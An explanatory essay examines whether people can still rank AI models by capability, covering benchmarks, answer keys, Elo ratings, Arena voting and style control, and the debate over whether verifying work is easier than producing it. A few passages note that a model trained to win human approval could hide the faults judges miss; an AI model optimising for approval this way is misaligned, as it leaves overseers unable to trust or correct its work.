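# Whether people can still judge which AI model is smarter

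## What it means to judge one AI model smarter than another

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes software or carries out longer jobs on request. Several companies release new models every few months. Developers have to decide whether a new model beats the old one or a competitor's before they release it, and customers have to decide before they pay for it. For a few years almost any attentive reader could help judge this, because the models made mistakes such a reader could see. Models now outperform most people in a growing number of fields, where fewer people can spot their mistakes. So it is an open question who can still tell which of two models is smarter.

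### Capability and its conditions

"Smart" is too loose to measure, so researchers talk about capability, meaning how well a model can perform a kind of task under stated conditions, such as the tools, time and computing power it is given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, defines capability in almost the same way and includes the phrase "in specific conditions".

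Those conditions can change a result greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case. ARC Prize tests models on small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. On the same test, it scored 99.9% when the harness, the software around the model, also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. With the simpler harness and a low setting for reasoning effort, it scored 17.5%.

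Who is better at a task can also depend on how much time they have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison between human experts and AI agents (models that act on their own with tools) on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. With two hours to work, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are old by now, and the amount of time experts need to overtake agents has probably changed.

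### Why "smarter" is a summary

A model can outperform specialists at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, reports two results from the same period. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

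The clock example is out of date, since leading models struggled with clocks and with counting objects "until recently", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*. But researchers have found other examples. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) set 85 picture puzzles that require the viewer to keep looking back at the picture, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs solved 24.7% to 50.6%, still far fewer than the people. The study did not include Astra, so this gap may be closing too.

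Researchers call this unevenness "jagged", a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It occurs within fields as well as between them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a clear, correct answer to one request and a confident but wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A judge who tries a handful of questions may therefore learn little about how a model will answer similar ones.

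"Smarter", then, means higher capability across many kinds of task, and somebody has to decide how much each kind counts. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 on images, and model B scores 80 and 70. If the two subjects count equally, B leads by 75 to 65. If mathematics makes up more than three quarters of the total, A leads. Only when one model is ahead on every kind of task does the weighting stop mattering. The picture puzzles give a real instance of a reversed order: Claude Fable 5 topped most reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time, yet GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 puzzles to its three. (Six puzzles is also too small a lead to rule out luck.)

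The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), raises a deeper objection to the word "smarter". She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition at all. Ranking models by capability doesn't require measuring cognition, because it compares what the models get done, whether or not they think. Her warning still applies to interpreting test scores, because a model can sometimes score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

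### Four jobs for a judge

A judge is whoever or whatever decides which output or model is better: a person, a panel, another AI model or a program. The judge may have to do any of four things:

- say whether one answer is right
- say which of two answers is better
- rank two models over many tasks
- say how large the gap between them is

A judge who can't solve a cubic equation may still be able to check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Suppose she asks two models to solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, and one answers 1, 2 and 3 while the other answers 1, 2 and 4. Substituting 4 gives 6 instead of 0, so she knows the second answer is wrong. Now suppose both models answer correctly and show their working. One found the solutions by trial and error, which happens to succeed on this equation, and the other used a method that works on every cubic. She can confirm that both answers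 are right, but she can't tell which model's working is better because she can't recognize a good method.

Suppose a judge ignores the working and counts each model's correct answers to 50 cubic equations. If both models get all 50 right, she has judged 100 answers correctly but still can't rank the models. If one gets 50 and the other 40, she can rank them on cubics, but she still doesn't know how far apart they are. On harder equations, the weaker model might do nearly as well as the stronger one or might solve none, and a ten-question lead on this set is compatible with either.

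The jobs don't always get harder in that order. A reader who can't tell whether either of two legal opinions is right may still notice that one contradicts itself and judge it worse.

### Where a verdict comes from

Most published comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Many benchmarks have an answer key, a stored set of correct answers that a program uses to mark the model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) says this method is popular partly because it is cheap and easy to repeat. People use their judgement before the test begins, when they choose the questions, settle the answers and decide what counts as a match. Sometimes nobody has to solve the problems to produce the key. In the rope-and-patch puzzles, a program generated each picture from a known layout, so the right count was already known, but people still picked the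 17 types of puzzle and required an exact match.

Answer keys also contain errors, so a better model can lose marks for a correct answer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 widely used benchmarks, though these included ambiguous questions and contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data) as well as wrong answers. Chiang and colleagues point out that for many complex tasks, a definitive answer to put in the key is hard or impossible to establish.

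Judging models by people's preferences requires no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, a visitor types any request, sees replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site asks for comparisons because its designers thought thousands of strangers were unlikely to apply one marking scheme consistently. The result depends entirely on human judgement, since voters choose both the question and the standard, and nobody checks their decisions.

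Experts grade long answers whose quality is a matter of degree. For example, a program can't check an olympiad proof written in ordinary prose by matching a single string of symbols, so a trained marker reads it and awards points for partial progress. People use judgement when they read the proof, write the marking scheme and choose who counts as an expert. A language model, which researchers call an AI judge in this role, can also replace the voter or the marker, but people write its instructions and have to decide whether to believe it.

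The remaining source is a machine check or a real-world outcome. A program can run new software against a set of tests or verify a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A real-world outcome might be that a forecast comes true or a drug works. Neither requires an opinion about the output, but people decide what to check and what counts as success, and they can get this wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

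Even when a count is correct, the result depends on choices such as how the human baseline is set. In ARC-AGI-3 a program counts the moves a player makes, and Astra, with the more generous harness, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of moves among those who finished each level, leaving out people who gave up. The baseline would be harder to beat if it were based on the best players, and easier if it somehow accounted for the people who gave up.

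### How votes become ratings

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, particularly when most pairs of models have seldom met. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), it also forms the basis of the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model gets one number. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then on the Elo scale

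P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes, leaving ties aside. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, but the leading models are much closer together. In March 2026, by Stanford HAI's figures, Anthropic's best model stood at 1,503 on the Arena, OpenAI's at 1,481 and DeepSeek's at 1,424. By the formula, Anthropic's model should win 53% of votes against OpenAI's, which it leads by 22 points, and 61% against DeepSeek's, which it leads by 79.

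Statisticians find the ratings that would make the votes people actually cast most probable under the formula. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 50 points to every rating doesn't change the predicted odds. The odds also multiply. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, the formula predicts that A beats C at six to one, even if no voter ever compared A and C.

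That is convenient, but it is an assumption. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that a single score per model gives the wrong odds when two models are near-copies, such as successive versions from one company. A company wants those odds when it decides whether a new version beats the old one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the method also requires an unbiased sample of match-ups and a chain of comparisons that links every model to every other.

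Even with perfect data, the rating measures what voters reward, and the formula has no term for correctness. If two models are equally accurate and voters pick the one with the friendlier tone 64 times out of 100, that model gets a 100-point lead. It would get the same lead if voters picked it that often because its answers were right more often. The lead also reflects only the questions those voters happened to ask. This matters beyond the leaderboard because developers commonly train chatbots using a reward model, a program that scores answers, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* notes that most reward models rest on the same formula.

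### When a test stops separating models

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are within statistical error and their scores approach the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models bunch together well below that level, the benchmark is called stagnated instead. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since two models can both surpass people and still differ measurably from each other.

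The saturation index is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark. Dividing this gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would produce, gives a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small compared with its standard error. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

That count deserves some caution because it depends on how the method handles test size. Test sizes vary enormously, so the method uses the square root of the number of questions to stop the biggest tests from dominating. If the best model scores 98% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 96%, the index is 0.87 using the square root (20), which is in the "high" band, but 0.06 using all 400 questions, which is in the "low" band. When the researchers made this switch on their own data, only 18.3% of the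 benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the order from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the order is more trustworthy than the figure of 29. The index also measures only how closely the top scores bunch together, so a high value can mean stagnation.

Companies use the word "saturate" more loosely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 98%. One model scoring near the maximum doesn't meet the stricter definition, because the test may still separate that model from weaker ones. But Astra's successor could score only slightly higher, so these tests could hardly show whether it is better, even if every answer is scored correctly.

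## The argument that people cannot rank models above their own level

When benchmarks stop separating the leading models, people rely on their own impressions. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that these impressions also fail once a model is more capable than its user. He published the essay on 22 November 2025, three months after OpenAI launched GPT-5 to a mostly disappointed public. By then he preferred one version of it, GPT-5-Codex, for programming because in his experience it solved more hard problems than its main rival. He wanted to explain why it had taken him months to find that out.

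His explanation starts with ordinary conversation. You can easily tell when someone is less able than you, because they miss your points or contradict themselves, but it is much harder to tell when someone is more able. They may confuse you, but so would a person talking nonsense, and a clever person who explains things well won't confuse you.

By this argument, if models improved by the same amount with every release, they would seem to improve quickly and then plateau. While they are below your level, each release removes mistakes you can see. Once they pass you, most of the remaining mistakes are ones you would miss, so each new release seems much like the last.

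Goedecke compares this to chess. He isn't a strong player and would lose to an engine from the early 1980s. If nobody had an objective way to measure chess ability, he would have been impressed as engines went from laughably bad to beating him every time, then thought progress had stopped. Yet by his account, modern engines have double the rating of 1980s engines. His scenario depends on the lack of an objective measure, but in reality two engines can play each other and anyone can read the result.

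If this argument is right, the impression that models have stopped improving is weak evidence that they have, because people would have the same impression if the models had passed their level. Seeing clear gains is more informative, because it implies that either the models haven't passed the person's level in that field or the person is judging them by something other than her own understanding of the answers.

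Goedecke also rejects the usual shortcuts. Benchmarks cover a small part of real work (SWE-bench tests only Python), and he is fairly confident that every model a big company releases beats the competition on some set of tests. Models used to fail people's personal trick questions, but they now pass the easy ones, and strong models sometimes fail a particular hard one for no clear reason. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Goedecke asks which drawing is better if one model puts the feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels.

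Other writers report the same difficulty. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that month, Willison wrote a post on why evaluating new models is "increasingly difficult". Palazzolo, in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, a column for The Information, reports hearing the same from researchers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* cites Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026 with differences on the main benchmarks that were tiny and did not show which model to use. But comparisons can become difficult for several reasons, and these reports alone do not show that the judge's own ability is one of them.

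### What the argument assumes

Goedecke doesn't list his premises, but the argument needs three:

- models outperform most people in the field
- telling better work from worse takes nearly as much skill as producing it
- the judge has no evidence except her own reading of the work

If all the premises hold in a field, most people can't rank two leading models in it. Only the few experts who are still better than the models, or close to them, can do so, and if there are no such experts, nobody can. Each premise can hold in one field and fail in another, so the argument may be right about research mathematics and wrong about travel plans. Each can also hold only partly. A judge who misses most mistakes but spots one in ten still has some evidence for ranking the models.

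### Whether models outperform most people

This premise is easiest to defend in mathematics. Very few adults could match Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new. Goedecke goes much further. He believes that GPT-5, when it reasons before answering, is smarter than the average person in most fields, but he gives no measurement to support this.

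Models' scores on exam-style benchmarks may be inflated by questions they have already seen. People have often claimed that models beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but its questions have been on the internet for years. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs that models had already seen them. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They also had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the original wording and 54.5% on the indirect wording.

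These results are a reason to discount old exam scores, but the exact figures are unreliable. The study also reports an 11.5-point drop for the same experiment when averaged by subject, which is hard to reconcile with the 7-point figure because the subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions. GPT-4o's score didn't drop, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points. (GPT-4o had written the new wordings, which may have suited it.) DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% on the original four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%, and this seems more likely to reflect a fault in the testing than the model's ability. The study's estimate that leaked questions add about four points to a score was calculated with a formula (accuracy × share flagged × 0.4), not measured.

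Its most dramatic figure is that 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorization. One of the two signs was that a model could fill in a word missing from the question. This doesn't show that the model had seen the question before, because good readers can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. All six models are also old now. Leaked questions also can't explain a model's success on problems written after its training.

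A better challenge to the premise comes from tasks with no answer key. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on. A task might involve a personnel decision in Germany, where the company has to consult its works council. Each task had a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer "solved" the task if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

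Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%. The specialists solved 92.4%, and graders ranked the specialist's answer first 74% of the time.

That gap is probably too wide. The specialists wrote answers to only 33 of the tasks, and each answered a question of their own, so they already knew what was on the checklist. The tasks were also filtered in a way that worked against models. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried each one, and if it met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the specialist had to rewrite the task or the checklist. This took about 30 attempts per task. The models also had no tools or files. The 74% figure is harder to explain away, because knowing the checklist helps less when graders rank the answers by preference.

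Even taken at face value, EuroExec's results compare models with hand-picked specialists, while the premise is about most people. A model can fall well short of an experienced finance director and still write a better plan than nearly anyone else. In that case, the argument's conclusion fits the field fairly well, since most people are below the models and the few experts still above them can grade them.

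Models also still make mistakes that anyone can see. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, summarizes a talk by Gostev, who runs several coding agents at once. He sometimes sends an agent an instruction meant for a different project, and the agent acts on it without pointing out the mismatch. You don't need to be a good programmer to recognize the agent's mistake. As long as such mistakes are common, an ordinary user can compare models by how often they make them, though the model that makes fewer obvious mistakes may not be better at the difficult part of the work.

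### Whether judging is easier than doing

Judging often takes less skill than doing. Someone who can't solve a cubic equation, for example, may still be able to check a solution. Wei gives two more examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, and a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while someone can quickly check whether the site works.

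Researchers have argued about how far this extends, mostly because they want to know whether people could safely hand AI safety research over to AI. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in that research, has summarized his position as "verification is easier than generation". John Wentworth, in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this belief. He thinks that if he researched in depth any of the things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways that he hadn't noticed but that made his life worse. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults.

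In the discussion under the post, he gives the example of neck pain he has often had from a badly angled screen. He adjusted his posture without noticing, and the pain came much later, when the cause was no longer obvious. A buyer can easily check that a chair holds her weight and feels comfortable for a minute, but not what it will do to her back over a year.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had argued against the stronger claim that verification is easy, not the claim that it is easier than generation. The second claim can be true even when both are hard. One critic wrote that hidden faults in a refrigerator wouldn't trouble him unless building a better one from scratch was easier than noticing them. Wentworth had acknowledged in the post that he was guessing at Christiano's underlying view, and another reader said his description of it wasn't accurate at all. By then Christiano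 had gone to work for the US government and largely withdrawn from public debate, so his current view may be different.

If Christiano is right that judging is easier than doing, a person can judge work somewhat above her own level, so she can keep ranking models for a while after they pass her. But she still can't judge work that is too far above her level. A student, for example, may be able to follow proofs she couldn't have found and still be lost when two models write proofs for specialists.

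How far it moves depends on what she has to check. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, where a correct solution is quick to check even if it is slow to find. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that most practical problems are outside this class, giving the example of shopping for a refrigerator. The buyer wants the one that is best by her long-term values, but she can't write those values down precisely, so she couldn't check a proof that a particular refrigerator was best for her.

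Producing something can also be easier than checking it. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. A customer buying software can sensibly reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, but the same approach works poorly for ranking models. If a judge marks down everything she can't follow, she ranks the models by how clear their work is to her, and a more capable model may lose because it used a better method that she didn't know.

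Some mistakes are hard to find but easy to confirm. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw that others could check. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a similar point about software in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but they can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real once a model points to it.

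A pairwise comparison can help in the same way, because the judge can look where the two answers contradict each other. Suppose two models give different answers about whether a small company can deduct an expense from its taxes. The judge only has to look up that rule instead of checking everything in both answers. This doesn't work when both answers contain the same mistake, or when neither contains a mistake and they differ in quality.

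It is also harder to show that a program has no bugs than to confirm a bug somebody has found. Wentworth relies on this asymmetry. He claims only that one hard-to-check property can be enough to make delegation unsafe, not that every important property is hard to check. Ranking has a lower standard, because a judge who misses many faults can still put two models in the right order if she notices more faults in the worse one. She gets the order wrong if the worse model's faults are the ones she tends to miss. This could easily happen if its developer trained it to win people's approval, because the developer, like Wentworth's manufacturers, would have fixed the faults people notice.

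Some faults also show only after people have acted on the work. A reader of Wentworth's post lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had built and used them, sometimes for decades. Most of the work EuroExec tested is of this kind. Nobody carried out the study's business plans, so even the specialists judged them by what they expected to happen.

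These cases suggest that the premise is true of only some work within a field. An ordinary user can tell which of two websites loads and takes payments, but probably can't tell which is more secure.

### What else a judge can go on

Goedecke's own experience counts against the third premise. He found out that GPT-5-Codex was good by using it at work. He gives a model a task that he is also working on and compares the results. This is slow, and it requires skill, because someone who isn't working on the problem has "no idea" whether the model's solution is any good. It can also waste his time if the model is bad. When he wrote the essay, he was still deciding whether two newer models were worth the effort.

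People can learn things about a model by using it that a single answer doesn't show. The RLHF Book lecture says that people discovered how Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differed by using them. The differences it lists are usability, how well each model fitted into a product, and behaviour over long tasks. A user can notice that a model finishes a day's work without getting stuck, even if she can't follow every step. She can also give it bigger and bigger jobs and see where it starts to fail.

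Many programmers seem to have noticed a jump in this way, in the same month that Goedecke explained why they might not. Willison describes November 2025 as an inflection point at which coding agents became more useful "in a very noticeable way". One account he collected is from Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents. Woolf began with simple programs that gathered information about YouTube videos and worked up to rewriting scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library.

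For these users, at least one of the premises was false. Either the models hadn't yet surpassed them at programming, or they could learn things from the results of the work that they couldn't learn from reading the code. But Willison and Woolf are experienced programmers, so their reports don't show that other people can judge which model is better. The users also knew which model they were using and had read what others thought of it, and widespread praise may make a release seem better than it is.

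Progress can also seem to plateau for reasons unrelated to the judge. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, suggests that for some tasks the past year's progress may mainly have allowed people to be lazier, in which case smaller models may already be good enough. If a model writes a perfectly adequate meeting summary, its successor can't do much better, and even the best judge would see little change. Mistakes also become rare. If one model is right 98% of the time and the next 99%, the new one makes half as many mistakes. But a user who asks each model 50 questions will see about one mistake from the old model and one or none from the new one, even if she recognizes every mistake.

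A judge can also ask another model for help. Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4-Pro grade the EuroExec answers, and it ranked the six models in the same order as the specialists did. It agreed with individual specialists more closely than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it was the better judge. A grader that mostly repeats the average order will match individuals fairly well even if it misses what is particular to each answer. It also gave the best models higher quality scores than people did, and the weakest models lower ones.

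The specialists often disagreed with one another. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match, is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Two specialists ranking the same answers reached only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the method. Ignoring ties, they put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet over all 413 tasks, their quality scores separated every model from the next one far more clearly than chance would explain, and about 100 tasks would have been enough to do this at the usual level of significance. The grading took more than 4,000 hours, with one specialist needing about five hours to assess the six answers to a task.

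### How far many votes can make up for weak judges

Pooling can do the same for ordinary raters, provided they are right slightly more often than they are wrong. In a made-up example, model A answers 60% of questions correctly, model B answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only B is right on 32% of questions (0.8 × 0.4), and only A is right on 12% (0.6 × 0.2). On the remaining 56%, both are right or both are wrong.

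Let d be the detection rate, which is the share of cases with one right and one wrong answer in which the judge can tell which is right. In all other cases, she guesses. B then wins 0.32d of the votes because judges recognize its correct answers, A wins 0.12d for the same reason, and the guesses split evenly. B's total share is

1/2 + d(0.32 − 0.12)/2 = 1/2 + d(0.8 − 0.6)/2

or 1/2 + 0.1d. The result depends only on the difference in accuracy, so it would be the same if the models tended to fail on the same questions.

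With n judgements, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.98/√n. B's expected lead over an even split exceeds that margin once there are about 96/d² judgements, where d is the detection rate, so halving the detection rate quadruples the number needed. The last column of the table shows what happens if judges who can't decide choose A's answer 52% of the time because they prefer its style.

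| Detection rate | B's share of votes | Votes needed | B's share if undecided judges lean towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | about 100 | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 55% | about 380 | 53.4% |
| 0.2 | 52% | about 2,400 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 51% | about 9,600 | 49.1% |

The vote counts are low estimates. With exactly that many votes, B would come out clearly ahead only about half the time, and raising this to 80% would take about twice as many. But a popular voting site can collect 20,000 votes. If the judges' guesses are fair, a crowd that misses nine out of ten differences can rank these two models correctly, so the argument that only experts can do it fails.

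The size of the lead is less reliable than the order. On the Elo scale, B leads A by 70 points when judges detect every difference and by only 7 when they detect one in ten, although neither model has changed. People who follow the ratings could therefore see a plateau only because judges are missing differences. Close competition also shrinks the lead, and even judges who detect every difference would need about 38,000 votes to separate a model that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time.

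A small preference for A's style distorts the result much more. At a detection rate of 0.1, judges recognize B's correct answer in only 3.2% of all votes and A's in 1.2%. They guess in the other 95.6%, choosing B 48% of the time. B therefore gets 49.1% of all votes and loses to A, the worse model. With 9,600 votes, A's lead would be just within the margin of error. With 100,000 votes, the margin would shrink to about 0.3 percentage points, and A's lead would look conclusive.

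More votes average out random guesses but not a preference that the voters share. In this example, A ranks first whenever the detection rate is below about 18%, no matter how many people vote. B regains first place only if the judges recognize more of the mistakes, or if someone measures their preference for A's style and corrects for it.

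## What ordinary people's votes between models measure

The largest public collection of votes between models comes from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, it ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Each vote compares two models, so models averaged about 43,000 votes each, though new models have far fewer.

### From a request to a rating

On Arena, anyone can type a request and vote between replies from two unnamed models, whose names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only while the models are anonymous, and the site draws two new models after each vote.

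Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), each pair must include at least one publicly available model, and new or leading models can come up more often. Arena reweights the votes so that this uneven sampling doesn't shift the ratings, which it calculates with the Bradley–Terry formula. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a rating. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

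Voters usually write the requests themselves. This helps when a voter wants a letter that sounds like her, because she is the best judge of whether it does. But people also ask questions because they don't know the answer, which makes it harder for them to judge between the two responses they get.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters for replies that reveal which model wrote them and for people whose votes look arbitrary. Since March 2026, the site has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, which it can do because it knows where each reply appeared and who made each model. It has no record of which replies were wrong,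 so it can't correct for mistakes that voters miss in the same way.

In the November standings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. The leader should win only 54% of votes against the tenth-placed model and 51% against the second, according to the formula. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although Arena had added GPT-6 Astra in September and OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on very hard mathematics problems. That score is compatible with the ranking because Arena presents the ranking as an answer to which model is "best at everyday chat", where few requests call for research mathematics.

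### Adjusting for length and formatting

A crowd with a small shared preference for one model's style can rank the worse model first, as the example with models A and B showed. Arena uses style control to try to measure such preferences and remove their effect on the rankings. LMSYS, the research group behind the original site, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024) to find out why the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

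For each vote, a program measures the length of both replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also counts the headings, lists and bold phrases. It then divides the difference between the two replies by their sum. For replies of 500 and 520 tokens, the result is about 0.02, and for replies of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. After rescaling these numbers so they can be compared, the program fits this equation to all the votes:

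log(odds that A wins) = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, each z is a difference in style, and each γ measures how strongly that difference sways voters. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The program can separate the effects of strength and style because a model's replies vary in length and it meets many different opponents. If longer replies tend to win whichever model wrote them, the program attributes this to length and lowers the ratings of models that usually write long replies.

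In August 2024, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Assuming the differences were rescaled by their standard deviations, as is usual, an increase of one standard deviation in a reply's length relative to its rival's adds about 43 rating points, while the same increase in lists adds about 5. Voters' tastes may have changed since then, but 43 points is more than the gap between first and tenth place today.

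The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Models can share a rank, so a move of several places may reflect only a few points.

| Model (August 2024) | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

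The two small models fell and both Claude models rose, so style explains at least part of what had puzzled LMSYS. Length matters more than formatting overall, but Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, presumably because it used little formatting.

Style control still changed the order of the top models in 2025. In a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from around April of that year, an early version of xAI's Grok 3 ranked first without style control and third with it. The size of the effect also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control to its web-search ranking because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. Arena has since published the history of its rankings, with and without style control for four of them, so outsiders can follow these shifts.

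Style control can also correct too much. LMSYS warns that when a reply works through its reasoning, it may be both longer and better. Suppose two models answer a question about tax, and only the longer answer mentions an exception that applies to the person asking. If she votes for that answer because of the exception, style control may still attribute some of her vote to length.

Style control corrects too little when voters respond to something nobody has measured, and flattery and unearned confidence are harder to measure than headings. Newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and positive or negative tone to the list of features it controls for.

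Even a perfect style adjustment would not change the voters' detection rate, so the ratings could rank two models correctly and still greatly understate the gap between them.

### What changes on harder requests

In November 2025, LMArena started a separate ranking for the 5.5% of requests that it classed as expert-level because they were specific and required deep reasoning. Some models with similar scores in the general ranking had very different scores in the expert one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two rankings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 and applying style control to both. Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,465 and 1,460 on general requests, but 1,440 and 1,545 on expert ones. By the formula, Opus should win slightly under half of the votes against Grok on general requests and 65% on expert ones.

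GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert requests than on general ones, while OpenAI's newer reasoning models scored 14 to 35 points higher. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert requests, and the others lost 9. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 gained 85 points with its reasoning mode off and only about 52 with it on.

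These differences show that two models can be nearly level in everyday chat and far apart on more demanding work. But we can't conclude from them that experts are better judges, because the requests change along with the voters. A hard request can make the weaker model fail in a way anyone would notice. LMArena also identifies experts by what they ask, without checking their qualifications, so a student who pastes in an assignment she can't solve may count as one. And the votes don't show whether the experts chose the correct answers.

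In the general ranking, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, and its best in November had 1,507, despite several new releases in between. A 4-point gain means the newer model should win about 51% of votes against the older one. Voters may be missing improvements, or everyday requests may leave little to improve, and the votes are consistent with both explanations.

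### Private testing and Llama 4

The most detailed criticism of the site came from researchers who had entered their own model. In passages quoted by Willison, they say that Aya Expanse, their open-weight model, which anyone can download, seemed to appear in comparisons less often than commercial models did. They asked the organizers about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. A company could test variants this way and publish only the best result.

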